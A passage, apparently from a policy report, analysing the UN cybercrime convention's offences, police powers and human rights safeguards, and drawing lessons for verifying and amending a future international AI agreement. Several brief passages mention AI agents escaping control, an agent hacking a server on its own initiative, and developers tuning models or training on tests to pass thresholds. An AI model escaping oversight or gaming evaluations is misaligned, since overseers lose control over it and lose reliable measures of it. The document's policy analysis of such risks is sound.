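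This breadth was part of a bargain. During the early 2024 negotiating session, *Cyber Convention Check-In* (2024), a running account by GI-TOC, a Geneva-based research group on organised crime, described a possible deal. Cooperation on electronic evidence would extend to serious crimes in general, the list of offences would be shorter, and states would agree on a way to add more crimes later. The final treaty has all three features.

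The demand for broad powers did not come only from authoritarian governments. Walker and Oliveira (2024) write in *The Final Call* that many countries' main objective was to collect and share electronic evidence, and that only a small number, including Canada and New Zealand, resisted the wide scope from early on. When Singapore proposed deleting the item on other crimes committed by computer, the EU, Switzerland and Japan agreed. Russia and Syria objected, and so did South Korea and the Caribbean states. Phone records can be evidence in ordinary crimes such as murder and kidnapping, and police who can't get them from abroad may be unable to solve the case.

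The Budapest Convention applies its police powers to the same three things as the UN convention. Its cooperation rules are broader in one respect, because they cover electronic evidence of any criminal offence, with no minimum sentence. The two also differ in membership, since any state can join the UN convention without the scrutiny that newcomers to the Budapest Convention face.

### A request about an insulted ruler

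Suppose a country called Arland punishes insulting its president with up to five years in prison. (Thailand punishes insulting its king with three to fifteen years.) A teacher in Arland uses a false name to post a cartoon mocking the president on a platform that stores its data in another country, Borland. Arland's police want to know who she is and what she has written in private messages.

Suppose a woman posts a cartoon online that insults the ruler of Arland, an imaginary country where this is a crime. Insulting a ruler is not one of the UN cybercrime convention's eleven offences, so Arland can't use the treaty to have her extradited if she leaves. But because she used a computer, Article 23 requires Arland to give its police the full set of investigative powers in her case. Under Article 27, they must be able to order a foreign company that offers its services in Arland to reveal a customer's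 name, address and payment details. A company with no staff or property there can ignore the order, but one with an office in the capital has employees whom the police can threaten.

Arland asks Borland for the private messages. The five-year penalty exceeds the four-year minimum, so Article 35 applies, and under Article 40 states by default give each other "the widest measure" of help.

Arland can first ask Borland to have the company preserve the data while Arland prepares a full request. Borland can't refuse just because insulting a president is legal there, unless it has made a reservation that allows this. It can refuse if it thinks helping would harm its essential interests, if its own law would forbid preserving the data in a similar domestic case, or if it suspects persecution. Otherwise the company must keep the messages for at least 60 days, and Arland can ask that nobody tell the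 teacher.

Dual criminality matters when Arland asks for the messages themselves. If insulting a president is not a crime in Borland, Article 40(8) lets Borland refuse, though it may still choose to help. Borland loses this ground for refusing if it punishes the same insult with even a small fine, because the act is then a crime in both countries. Meduza describes a stricter rule than the text contains, with interception available when both countries treat the act as a serious crime.

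Borland still has other grounds for refusal. Under Article 40(21) it may refuse a request that it considers likely to harm its sovereignty, security, basic legal principles or "other essential interests". Article 36 lets it withhold personal data that its privacy laws do not allow it to send. Under Article 40(22) it has no duty to help if it has "substantial grounds for believing" that Arland is prosecuting the teacher for her political opinions. Arland will reply that it punishes every insult, whatever the insulter's politics, but Borland decides whether those grounds exist.

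The treaty therefore allows Borland to refuse to hand over the teacher's messages. Borland must give reasons, and it must consult Arland before relying on Article 40(21). But Borland may not consider the request carefully, because its officials may have hundreds of others to handle or its government may want a favour from Arland. Arland might also describe the case as fraud. Article 40(19) forbids Arland to use the messages in a different prosecution without Borland's consent, but Borland has no way to check whether Arland complies. And if the two countries already have their own treaty on legal assistance, that treaty's rules on refusal normally apply in place of most of Article 40.

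The example is close to real cases. Atlantic Council's *The UN finally advances a convention on cybercrime* describes Russia's offence of displaying "extremist" symbols, which can include the rainbow flag. A first conviction brings up to fifteen days in detention, but a repeat offence brings up to four years, which makes it a serious crime under the convention.

### Three safeguards

Article 6 applies to the whole convention. Its first paragraph requires states to carry out the convention consistently with their obligations under human rights law. The second paragraph, which came from a Canadian proposal, provides that nothing in the convention permits the "suppression of human rights or fundamental freedoms", and names freedom of expression, opinion, religion and assembly among them. Walker and Oliveira consider it the strongest provision against abuse of the convention, since the other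 safeguards belong to particular chapters.

Article 24 sets conditions on the police powers. States must apply the principle of proportionality, under which an intrusion must not be excessive for its purpose. "As appropriate" and in accordance with their own law, they must also provide review by a judge or another independent body, a remedy for people whose rights the police violate, stated grounds for using a power, and limits on its scope and duration. Brazil also wanted the principle of legality, under which officials may use only powers that the law clearly gives them, but the final text mentions only proportionality.

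Negotiators fought hardest over whether the conditions should also apply when one state acts for another. Article 24(4) applies them in that case, so Borland's police need the same warrant to read the teacher's messages for Arland as they would in a case of their own. Some governments tried to delete that provision in the last days of the talks, according to a letter from Access Now.

New Zealand proposed Article 40(22), which lets states refuse to help with persecution. Costa Rica also asked for a ground for refusing requests about political offences, but negotiators left it out. The Budapest Convention has such a ground. In Arland's case, a political-offence ground would have been simpler to use, because Borland would have had to judge only the offence, not Arland's motive.

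These provisions all depend on national law, which weakens them. If Arland's law lets a police chief approve interception without a judge, Arland will say that independent review is not "appropriate". Human rights obligations also differ between states. China, for example, has signed but not ratified the main UN treaty on civil and political rights. EFF's *The UN General Assembly and the Fight Against the Cybercrime Treaty* (2024) reports that some governments already regard the safeguards as purely a matter for their domestic law.

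### Iran's votes to delete them

Even these safeguards were too much for some delegations. On 8 August 2024 Iran asked the committee to vote on deleting each of them, and the official record gives the results:

| Proposal | For deletion | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete Article 6(2), on fundamental freedoms | 23 | 102 | 26 |
| Delete Article 24, on conditions for police powers | 11 | 110 | 30 |
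| Delete Article 40(22), on refusing to help with persecution | 25 | 109 | 17 |

Russia voted for all three deletions. India, Egypt and Iraq supported deleting Articles 6(2) and 40(22). China abstained on Article 6(2) and voted to delete Article 40(22). Malaysia voted to delete Article 6(2) but to keep the other two. None of the first three states to ratify the convention, Azerbaijan, Qatar and Vietnam, voted to keep any of the three safeguards.

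Iran gave its reasons the next day in its *Explanation of Position* (2024), arguing that UN treaties on corruption and organised crime contain no human rights provisions, that other UN bodies deal with rights, and that including rights in a criminal treaty would politicise police work. This is partly right. Walker and Oliveira also regard the new provisions as a step beyond earlier criminal justice treaties. But the corruption and organised crime treaties let a state refuse to extradite someone whom another state wants to punish for political opinions. Article 37 of the UN cybercrime convention repeats that rule, and Iran didn't ask for a vote on it. Article 40(22) extends the same protection to people's data.

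In the wider disagreement behind the votes, China and Iraq argued that human rights should not become an obstacle to cooperation, according to CADE. New Zealand, Canada and others replied that leaving rights out would hinder cooperation, presumably because their courts and companies would be reluctant to hand over data without such protections.

States that lost the votes can still make reservations when they join. Iran said it maintained its objections to all three provisions and would interpret the convention consistently with its own laws and religious values. EFF argues that states should not be allowed to opt out of the safeguards. Under the general law of treaties, a reservation is invalid if it defeats a treaty's object and purpose, and EFF considers the safeguards essential to the convention. A government could answer that the convention's stated purpose is to fight cybercrime.

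### The critics' case and the defenders' reply

Human Rights Watch (2024) urged states not to ratify the convention, objecting that it obliges them to set up broad surveillance powers and to cooperate on crimes that involve no computer system, without adequate safeguards. EFF expects the convention to matter most between states that have no legal assistance treaty with each other, in some cases because one of them has a poor human rights record. Such a state would gain a channel for legal assistance that others had deliberately withheld.

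EFF also objects that the convention accommodates the harshest national practices. Some countries make companies store everyone's communications records, which courts elsewhere have ruled unlawful. A state may answer a foreign request with records obtained this way. The Global Network Initiative, a coalition that includes technology companies and rights groups, warns in *GNI Calls on Member States Not to Support the UN Cybercrime Convention* (2024) of a "permission structure" for surveillance and prosecution across borders.

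Business groups were most worried by Article 28(4), which lets police order anyone who knows how a system works, or how its owner protects it, to give them the information they need for a search. The International Chamber of Commerce feared that governments would use it to make engineers reveal encryption keys or flaws nobody else had found. Infosecurity Magazine's *UN Adopts Controversial Cybercrime Treaty* reports that the Chamber, several campaign groups and the UN human rights office all asked for Articles 28 to 30 to be removed during the negotiations. The human rights office nevertheless acknowledged in its *Submission of the Office of the United Nations High Commissioner* (2024) that cybercrime endangers people's rights and that a UN convention could reduce impunity.

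The American delegation defended the text on two grounds. The first, set out in InDepthNews' *US Supports UN Cybercrime Treaty But With Reservations*, was that the convention requires safeguards, so a government that uses it to suppress free expression breaks a binding obligation. The second was that other states can respond to abuse. Jonathan Shrier, an American representative at the UN, said that the United States would demand accountability from any government that misused the treaty and that countries should refuse requests that violate its human rights protections, according to The Record.

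The example of the teacher supports the defenders on refusal, since Borland has several lawful ways to refuse. It also supports them on novelty, because two authoritarian governments could exchange her messages today without any treaty. The defenders are weaker on accountability. The treaty doesn't assign anyone to decide whether Arland has broken its obligation. States can opt out of the international court, and Walker and Oliveira note that the convention doesn't require any review of how states apply it. The critics are also right that the powers have more force than the safeguards, because Arland must create the powers, while its own law decides most of the safeguards.

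That imbalance could grow. Anjum and Abdalla report that some 2026 proposals for a protocol would add powers such as online undercover operations.

### What AI inspectors might watch

Police surveillance under the convention begins with a suspected crime. Verification, which is how parties to an agreement check that the others comply, has to work when nobody is under suspicion, because it is meant to give early warning of a dangerous project that a government or company is hiding. An AI agreement therefore can't rely on reasonable suspicion to keep surveillance narrow and has to limit what inspectors may look at instead.

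Chips are the least intrusive thing to monitor. A handful of companies make the specialised processors needed for large AI models, so states could keep a register of who buys them and where they are. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in May 2025, would require exported advanced chips to include a way to confirm their location. MIRI's draft treaty would go further and move every cluster more powerful than sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips into declared facilities.

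The number is this small because a hidden cluster of sixteen H100s, which performs at most about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, would need two years at full speed to reach the draft's limit of 10^24 operations. It would reach 10^22, where the draft's monitoring starts, in about a week. A register of chips reveals almost nothing about private individuals, except for the few who own that much hardware. But it doesn't show what the owners do with their chips.

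Data centres are also hard to hide. Twenty thousand H100s draw about 14 megawatts before cooling, roughly the consumption of ten thousand American homes. Satellites, electricity records and visits can confirm that a site exists. But from outside, a data centre training a dangerous model looks much like one answering customers' questions or forecasting the weather.

To tell these apart, inspectors have to examine the work itself, for example by reading the logs of a training run, measuring how much data passes between chips, or repeating a small part of the run to see whether the result matches the developer's records. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) concludes that states could eventually check rules on large-scale AI in six largely independent ways. One uses security features built into chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them,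 and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. The paper also warns that many of the technologies don't exist yet or haven't faced serious attempts to defeat them, and that the system needs guardrails against abuse. Inspectors at this level learn a company's trade secrets but nothing about its users.

Cloud computing extends the monitoring to customers, because developers can rent chips instead of owning them. A developer who wants to stay below a compute limit can rent from several providers at once. Ten runs of 10^23 operations look unremarkable to ten separate companies, although they total 10^24. Only someone who knows the customers' identities and can compare records between providers would notice.

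The United States has begun to control this kind of access. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026). It closed a gap that had let Chinese developers use such chips in other countries without importing them. To comply, a data centre in Malaysia, for example, has to find out who its large customers are and who owns them, because a Chinese developer could rent through a subsidiary with a local name.

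The rule is a useful precedent because it covers companies that rent a great deal of computing and does not affect a student who rents one chip for an afternoon. But it selects customers by nationality rather than danger, so a Chinese firm that wants to design aircraft wings may need the licence when a reckless laboratory elsewhere does not. An international agreement could hardly use that test, since China would have to accept the agreement.

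Users' conversations are the most intrusive records inspectors could ask for, because people tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and politics. But requests for help with a weapon would also appear there, and AI companies already scan conversations automatically for misuse.

Scanning produces many false alarms when few people are guilty. In the earlier example, a model has ten million users, 1,000 of whom use it to break into computers. A filter that catches 90% of the attackers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would produce 900 correct alarms and almost 100,000 false ones, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged users would be attackers. A company can respond to a false alarm by declining to answer the user, but if the alarm goes to a foreign government, an innocent person may end up with an intelligence file.

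### Which definitions require watching people

How far inspectors must go depends mainly on what the agreement prohibits.

| What the agreement restricts | What inspectors need | Whom it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in training | Chip registers, electricity records, training logs | Companies |
| A model's test scores | The model and a secure place to test it | Companies |
| Uplift | The model and people willing to take part in a trial | Companies and volunteers |
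| A developer's purpose | Internal messages and interviews | Employees |
| Use by unapproved customers | Customers' identities | Customers |
| Harmful use | Conversations | All users |
| Research on forbidden methods | Scientists' papers, notes and discussions | Researchers |

Inspectors can check the first three almost entirely at facilities. A training limit is the easiest to check, but checking training runs would not have caught OpenAI's escaped agents, which ran on finished models.

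Test scores and uplift measure the danger more directly, and checking them still doesn't require reading users' messages, because inspectors bring their own questions. But inspectors need access to the unrestricted model, which governments and companies will be reluctant to show to rivals. A developer could also hide a stronger version, so these definitions work only alongside some check on chips and data centres.

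Definitions based on purpose or use push inspectors to monitor people. Suppose an agreement banned using AI to design a biological weapon. To confirm that all parties obeyed it, an inspector would need to see what everyone was asking AI systems. The rule is sensible as a criminal law, where the police investigate after something makes them suspicious, but it would be a very bad verification standard.

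Drafters can often avoid the need to monitor users by placing obligations on developers instead. If the agreement requires a company to make its model refuse help with biological weapons, inspectors can open ordinary accounts and try to get that help. They can also test the company's filters on invented conversations, without reading real ones. Inspectors would learn how well the safeguards work, but not whether someone has already got past them. The company and the local police would still have to find that out.

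This solution fails for models whose weights are public, because there is no company to inspect and no account to test. Officials could enforce a rule against retraining such a model to remove its safeguards only by searching private machines or watching what people download and post. Doing so without suspicion would be more intrusive than anything in Articles 27 to 30. The remaining options are to test the model at the developer's premises before publication and to rely on ordinary police work afterwards.

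Whistleblower programmes would enforce MIRI's proposed ban on some kinds of research less intrusively than reading scientists' email, since they depend on a colleague choosing to report a violation. They work less well in countries where reporting is dangerous.

Even a modest agreement could give police more data to obtain under their existing surveillance powers. If negotiators required AI companies to store users' conversations so that inspectors could sample them, police could demand the same records under Article 27, and foreign police could request them through Article 40. If Arland's teacher had asked a chatbot for help with her cartoon's caption, the stored conversation would be electronic evidence of a serious crime.

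An AI agreement could provide that states may use verification records only to check compliance. Article 60 of the UN cybercrime convention leaves room for such a rule, because it preserves states' other rights, restrictions and obligations under international law. But governments could still read the records, so the rule would work only if they obeyed it. A safer agreement would not require companies to keep users' conversations, because the convention's production orders cover only data that someone already holds.

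## Agreeing the text and changing it later

Much of the UN convention's loose wording comes from the way the committee took decisions. Governments that disagreed about an article could often accept it once it contained "may require" or "as appropriate". Negotiators of an AI agreement would face the same pressure to loosen the wording. Because the technology changes quickly, the agreement would also need a way to correct a definition after states had joined.

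### A vote that neither side could win

In a 2019 resolution, the General Assembly told the committee to write a "comprehensive" convention, which gave Russia its main argument for a long list of offences. Under a 2021 resolution, the committee had to seek consensus and could vote on matters of substance only after its chair reported that every effort to agree had failed. A proposal then needed two-thirds of the states present and voting, instead of the simple majority that Assembly committees normally require. Brazil had pressed for the higher threshold.

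In 2019, states voted 79 to 60 to open the talks. If the same 139 states had voted on a finished treaty under the two-thirds rule, it would have needed 93 votes, and 47 opponents could have stopped it. Neither Russia's supporters nor the Budapest group could have adopted their own text, but each could have blocked the other's.

A text passes by consensus if no delegation objects when the chair asks, even if not every delegation agrees with it. A government that dislikes one phrase has to decide whether the phrase is bad enough to hold up the whole treaty.

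The committee worked from drafts that put rival wordings side by side in square brackets. The United Nations' *Consolidated negotiating document*, from December 2022, offered two terms for the treaty's subject in its preamble, and a September 2023 draft (UNODC, 2023) still had both. In a note on working methods for the session that produced the later draft, UNODC asked delegations not to reintroduce positions "that do not enjoy broad support". That helped the states that wanted a short list of offences, because others could not keep proposing an offence with thirty backers. Even so, GI-TOC's *Endgame* reported before the January 2024 session that delegates had reached consensus on none of the key issues.

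Governments that were short of time borrowed language they had already accepted in other treaties. According to Digital Watch's *Ad Hoc Committee on Cybercrime*, their drafting suggestions included provisions from the UN Convention against Corruption, among others. AI negotiators will have much less to borrow, since no treaty in force contains a capability threshold.

Delegations negotiating an AI agreement may also trust one another less than they did in the cybercrime talks. An account published by the Russian Embassy in Bangladesh describes a search of the cybercrime draft for "logic bombs" and "Easter eggs", meaning weaknesses that other delegations might have planted in the wording. If delegations suspected such weaknesses in a treaty about fraud and hacking, they will look hard for them in a text that limits their own laboratories.

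### What consensus cost

Delegations often made a condition optional when they could not agree on it, as with dishonest intent in the article on illegal access. If they could not agree on a standard, as with the safeguards on police powers, they referred to each state's own law. Global Network Initiative's *Shaping the UN Cybercrime Convention* argues that negotiators deliberately left key definitions open and put off the most important questions until states apply the convention or negotiate a protocol.

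Some governments accepted one part of the text in exchange for another. The UK government said in 2024 that it had joined the consensus because the human rights safeguards balanced the convention's broad cooperation and "intrusive procedural powers". Those safeguards depend heavily on national law, so they provide less of a balance in some countries than in others.

A government that does not want to endorse a passage but will not block the text can dissociate itself from the passage, as Russia did over the convention's title. Dissociation doesn't change the text or create an exemption, but it puts the objection on record, so the government can cite it when joining later with a reservation. Meduza reports that Russia plans to make a separate statement on the title when it ratifies.

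These compromises do limited damage in criminal law. If Azerbaijan punishes less hacking than its neighbours, some foreign investigators will not get its help. The damage would be greater in an AI agreement. Suppose negotiators could not choose between OpenAI's 2021 baseline for measuring uplift and Anthropic's 2023 one, and let each state pick. The same model might then count as dangerous in one country but not in another. Developers would have a reason to move, and every government would have a reason to choose the later year. A condition that determines whether a model is covered should therefore be the same for every party, even if agreeing on it takes longer.

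### Forty parties, then sixty

Delegations also had to decide how many ratifications would bring the convention into force. Proposals ranged from 30, the figure in the UN corruption convention, to 60. They settled on 40, as in the UN convention on organised crime. A low figure lets willing states start early, but it can also let a small group set the working rules for everyone who joins later.

The corruption convention got the 30 ratifications it needed to enter into force in under two years, and the organised crime convention got its 40 in about two and a half. Propp and Kennedy-Mayo expected the cybercrime convention to need several years. It had three or four ratifications thirteen months after the Hanoi signing ceremony.

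Article 61 of the United Nations text allows protocols, which bind only those parties to the convention that separately join them. Under Article 62, the Conference of the States Parties, the regular meeting of states that have joined the convention, cannot consider adopting a protocol until the convention has 60 parties. The Conference must try for consensus. If that fails, it can adopt a protocol "as a last resort" by a two-thirds majority of the parties present and voting.

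With exactly 60 parties, all voting, a protocol would need 40 votes, and 21 votes against would block it. The EU's 27 members could block one by themselves if they had all ratified. Two-thirds of them have signed, according to Propp. Only parties to the convention can vote in the Conference, so governments that oppose a broad protocol have a reason to ratify early.

Amending the convention itself would be even slower. No party can propose an amendment until five years after the convention enters into force, and an adopted amendment binds only the states that ratify it, so neighbouring states could end up with different versions of the same offence.

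An AI agreement that copied these figures could still fail, because forty ratifications would restrain few leading developers without the United States and China. A treaty can instead name the states that must ratify it. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests names 44, and it has never entered into force because several of them, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. A compromise would be to require ratification by the United States, China and a modest number of other countries, without letting every country that might one day matter hold up the treaty.

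### The proposals for a protocol

According to UNODC, the General Assembly told the committee to negotiate a protocol covering "additional criminal offences as appropriate". Governments that want more offences can stress "additional", and the others can answer that none may be appropriate. The committee has two ten-day sessions, one in Vienna from 18 to 29 January 2027 and one in New York in 2028. It could therefore finish drafting long before the convention has 60 parties. At three or four ratifications a year, that would take fifteen to twenty years, though the pace could pick up.

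Russia submitted a complete draft in June 2026. According to Anjum and Abdalla, it covers offences involving terrorism, extremism, public disorder, historical content, arms and drugs, inducing suicide, personal data and the criminal use of AI. A catch-all clause would cover any other intentional unlawful act that is committed through a computer system and causes substantial harm. A similar clause failed in February 2024. States can already punish such acts under their own law, so the main thing the clause could add is a claim to other states' help.

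Russian officials justify the draft by pointing to real problems. Russia's UN ambassador, Vasily Nebenzya, told a Security Council briefing in August that a protocol was needed to stop terrorists from using new technologies, РАПСИ reported. Grigory Lukyantsev of the foreign ministry cited the recruitment of teenagers through social networks and online games.

#### Russia's AI offence

Lukyantsev described the AI offence as "the use of artificial intelligence technologies for unlawful purposes", according to РАПСИ (translated from Russian). His word for "unlawful", *protivopravny*, means contrary to law in general and is broader than "criminal". Meduza reports that Russia's original 2017 draft convention also covered administrative offences.

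Suppose a landlord asks a chatbot to write a notice to a tenant, knowing that it gives her less time to leave than housing law requires. On the wide reading of "unlawful", he has committed an international offence by using AI for something that might otherwise lead only to a fine. If "unlawful" means only "criminal", the offence covers little that isn't already a crime, and its main effect would be to punish a fraudster twice, or more severely, because he used AI.

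The description also leaves open whose law applies. If the teacher in Arland drew her cartoon of the president with an image generator, Arland would say that she had used AI unlawfully. The protocols to the organised crime convention treat their offences as offences under the main convention. If the cybercrime protocol did the same, Arland could ask Borland to extradite her. A court in Borland would probably answer that insulting a president is lawful there, but the description would not require that answer.

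Sergei Plokhov of the Russian prosecutor general's office wants the protocol to define "artificial intelligence" and "artificial intelligence technologies", according to РАПСИ. Those definitions would not help the landlord, because the doubt is over the word "unlawful", not over whether a chatbot is AI.

Russian legal scholars have raised related difficulties in discussing a change to their criminal code. Ekaterina Torkunova, a professor at the Moscow institute MGIMO, favours a separate AI offence but asked whether the developer, the user or someone else in control should be liable (РАПСИ). Her colleague Elina Sidorenko asked how such a rule would apply to a criminal who gets a psychological profile of his victim from an AI system. She added that investigators often don't know where the system is located, so it is unclear which court should hear the case (РАПСИ).

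#### China's AI offence

According to Anjum and Abdalla, China's August 2026 proposal would criminalise intentionally spreading false information using AI. "Intentionally" could mean only that the person meant to spread the information, or also that they knew it was false. Under the first reading, a woman who forwards an AI-generated photograph of a flood, believing it to be real, would be guilty. A satirist who posts an AI-generated video of a minister would be guilty under either reading, because the offence as Anjum and Abdalla describe it requires no intent to deceive and no harm. The offence would not cover a swindler who writes his lies without AI. It would cover a swindler who uses AI to fake a relative's voice, but the convention's article on fraud already does.

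China's domestic plans suggest how its government might use the offence. According to Human Rights Watch (2026), a draft Chinese cybercrime law would make internet companies monitor users and report AI-generated "rumors" to the police. China had also proposed a false-information offence in the main talks. The British government wrote in its submission on the treaty, quoted in The Record, that the offences "should not undermine the exercise of freedom of expression or opinion".

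Another part of the Chinese proposal could matter more to AI companies. It could make providers of advertising, payment services and technical support liable if they "knew or should have known" that criminals were using their services. This could help police pursue the businesses that keep online scam operations running. But if "technical support" included access to a model, a company with ten million users would find it hard to deny that it should have known some of them were criminals. The convention's article on hacking tools, by contrast, requires that a seller intend the tool to be used for a crime.

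#### The governments urging restraint

Most of the other governments whose submissions Anjum and Abdalla and Digital Watch describe want a narrower protocol or doubt that they need one.

| Government | Position in 2026 | What it would demand of an AI offence |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Assess needs and gaps first; add only clearly defined, cyber-specific offences | Evidence that present law fails |
| Norway | Add nothing where technology does not materially change the conduct, or where another instrument covers it | Proof that AI changes the nature, scale or impact of the crime |
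| UK | Ask whether the convention is insufficient, then whether other international frameworks leave a real gap | A gap in both |
| New Zealand | New technology alone does not justify new duties | A reason beyond the use of AI |
| Brazil | Continue the talks, but leave out offences without enough international agreement | Wide support |
| United States | Decide whether a protocol is needed before discussing its contents | The convention in force and tested first |

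Digital Watch's *UN Cybercrime Convention Protocol talks reveal competing visions* lists Nigeria and Ecuador alongside Brazil as supporters of a limited protocol. CADE's *UN cybercrime protocol talks expose disagreements* explains that the type of offence matters so much to the cautious group because hacking offences concern attacks on machines, while the disputed proposals concern what people publish, and national definitions of extremism differ widely.

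The American position is the easiest to defend, since nobody can yet say where an unused treaty falls short. But waiting harms countries that are losing money to scam centres now. The British test lets them make their case before the convention enters into force.

Using AI to break into a bank fails the first part of the British test, because the offence of illegal access already covers it. An agent that breaks into a supplier's server on its own initiative probably passes both parts, because the cybercrime convention requires a person who acted intentionally and no other global treaty covers the case. Publishing the weights of a model able to help build a biological weapon may also pass, because the Biological Weapons Convention forbids states to help anyone make such weapons but sets no test for an AI model. The Russian and Chinese offences, as described, both concern people who use AI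 on purpose, where the cybercrime convention has the fewest gaps.

Governments could check this against experience, as the EU's submission suggests. *The UN cybercrime treaty and AI* (Marotta and Madnick, 2025) assesses the convention against more than 70 documented AI-enabled incidents from 2023 to 2025. Negotiators could sort such a collection into cases that existing offences cover, cases that states fail to prosecute, and cases that no offence covers, which are the only ones that support adding new wording.

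### Who may be in the room

The committee must also finish the rules of procedure for the Conference. It did not finish them in January 2026 because states could not agree on Rules 16 and 17, which govern the participation of organisations outside government. Mexico's compromise proposal became the basis for further talks. According to Anjum and Abdalla, states still disagree about how long accreditation should last, when observers may speak, and whether they may refer to the situation in a particular country. If they may not, a rights group could tell the Conference that some states prosecute security researchers but could not name those states.

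According to GI-TOC, the committee's Brazilian chair, Eduardo Paes Saboia, said after the failure that cybercriminals "are cheering". GI-TOC had expected discussion of a protocol to wait until the rules were final. Governments sent in their proposals anyway, so delegates will bring both disputes to Vienna.

Outsiders had more access to the original talks. According to UNODC, organisations with consultative status at the UN could attend, as could companies, universities and campaign groups that the committee approved. The chair also held separate consultations with them, starting with two days in Vienna in March 2022.

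Observers had much less influence on the wording. They could speak but not make formal proposals, so an idea needed a government to sponsor it. The security experts' letter changed none of the offences, and the clause on researchers appeared only after El Salvador raised the subject. Business and rights groups failed to get the surveillance articles removed. The list of offences did shrink, as rights groups had asked, but Western governments wanted that too, so it is hard to say how much the rights groups contributed.

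An AI negotiation would need more from outsiders, because most of the people who know how to test a leading model work for developers or a few government institutes. The Wassenaar members consulted too late on their 2013 definition of intrusion software. Security engineers found the problems after governments had adopted the text, and correcting the controls took four years. Developers have an interest in the result, so negotiators should also hear from academic testers and publish what each group proposed. The EU has invited outside comment before settling its position, through a European Commission call for evidence on the protocol and the rules of procedure. Global Network Initiative's *GNI Submission to the European Union’s call for evidence* (2026) was one of the replies.

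### Keeping an AI definition current

The Budapest Convention has lasted partly because its parties can apply its 2001 offences to newer methods of attack without amending the text. Their committee does this through guidance notes, which no parliament has to ratify. This works for "data interference", which is general enough to include ransomware, but it would not work for a numerical threshold, because a committee can't interpret 10^25 operations to mean 10^24.

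The UN convention makes parties wait five years before proposing an amendment. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, they would be 243 times as efficient by then (3^5). A threshold of 10^25 training operations would no longer cover models that would have taken up to 2.4 × 10^27 operations when the treaty was written.

#### A fixed core and a technical annex

Drafters of other treaties have solved this problem by putting the prohibition in the main text and the details in an annex that states can change more easily. The Chemical Weapons Convention keeps its list of chemicals for declaration and inspection in an annex. After an attack with a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England, in March 2018, the convention's members added those agents to the list. The change took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the attack. The delay did little harm to the prohibition, since using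 the poison was already illegal under the main text.

An AI agreement could follow the same division. Its core would forbid states from letting anyone develop or release a system that gives severe uplift with weapons of mass destruction, or that its operators cannot control. The annex would contain the computing threshold, the approved tests, the scores that trigger closer examination, and the baseline for measuring uplift. A developer that passed every test in the annex but knew its model was dangerous would still breach the core, so developers would gain less by training a model to score just below a limit.

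This arrangement's weakness is its core, which would be as vague as the red lines scientists have already proposed. States would argue about its meaning whenever the annex did not cover a case. That would still be better than an annex alone, because states could at least argue that the treaty covered a new danger.

#### Who may change the annex

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, has a faster and a slower procedure for changing its controls. Under the faster one, parties can tighten the schedule for a chemical already on the treaty's list by consensus or, failing that, by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both developing and developed countries. The change binds all parties, including those that voted against it, about six months after official notice. Controlling a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that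 ratify it.

AI negotiators could use the fast procedure to lower a computing threshold or replace a test that every new model passes, and the slow one to cover a new kind of danger. Adding harmful manipulation would require the slow procedure, since the EU's code includes it and California's law does not. Moving the baseline for uplift from 2021 to 2023 could release a generation of models from the rules, so it should require the slow procedure or a larger majority, even though it looks like a technical adjustment.

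The voting rule would be contentious too. With one vote per state, countries that have no AI industry could impose limits on the few that do. If the leading developers' governments had a veto, the states most likely to resist a stricter threshold could block it, although everyone shares the risk. The Montreal formula suggests a compromise that requires separate majorities among states that host large developers and among all the others. If the first group had only two or three members, this would come close to giving each of them a veto, so the definition of that group would matter as much as the voting rule. The EU can move faster because it has a single executive, the European Commission, which can change the AI Act's computing threshold itself unless the Parliament or the member governments object.

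#### Expiry dates

A threshold that expires after, say, two years forces governments to review it. What happens at expiry matters more than the date, because if the limit lapses by default, any state that dislikes it can end it by blocking renewal. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026 with no successor.

Negotiators could reverse that incentive by making the default stricter. The computing threshold might fall by two-thirds each year, roughly matching a threefold yearly gain in efficiency, unless the parties voted to keep it. Governments that wanted a looser rule would have to produce evidence and win votes. A divided Conference might do nothing while the threshold fell to the level of ordinary university projects, so the automatic reduction should stop at a floor that the parties fix in advance.

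#### A role for scientists

Diplomats can't judge whether a hacking test still distinguishes strong models from weak ones, so they need outside advice. One precedent is the UN's drug treaties, under which the World Health Organization assesses a substance and a commission of governments votes on whether to control it. Under the 1971 treaty on psychotropic drugs, the WHO's findings are decisive on medical and scientific questions, but the commission may also weigh economic, social and legal factors.

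The General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025, with 40 members who serve as individuals. The panel could supply the evidence that starts a review, for example by reporting how quickly algorithms are improving. But its mandate is to summarise existing research without prescribing policy, and it covers only non-military uses of AI. It has no right to examine unreleased models, which are often the ones a threshold needs to cover.

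Testing would need a body with its own laboratory and access to developers' models, perhaps a group of national institutes like Britain's. It would have to keep its test questions secret, because developers could train on published ones. OpenAI suspected this had happened with ExploitBench. States would have to accept a verdict they could not fully check. They might tolerate that if institutes from rival countries ran the same test separately and the body published the results whenever the institutes disagreed. The panel could review the methods without seeing the questions, and governments would still vote on where to set the limit.

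## Testing a draft definition on hard cases

Drafters could combine the choices described so far in one short clause, then test it on people and organisations they mean to restrict and on others they don't. The table compares a strict clause with a loose one, both of them illustrations that no government has proposed. The strict clause takes its harm figures from California's SB 53 and its computing limit from the EU's AI Act, and its other numbers are placeholders. The loose clause copies the weak features of the UN cybercrime convention and the proposals for its protocol.

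| Element | Strict clause (illustrative) | Loose clause (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | "Severe harm" means more than 50 deaths, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident involving a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack, or a model acting outside human control. | "Harm" includes significant harm to persons, property, public order or state security. |
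| Capability | A model has a "dangerous capability" if, with its safeguards off and after any retraining that costs less than $1 million, it at least doubles novices' success rate on a task in the annex, or passes a hacking or autonomy test there. | A "dangerous AI technology" is one that can cause harm, or that someone designed or adapted primarily to cause it. |
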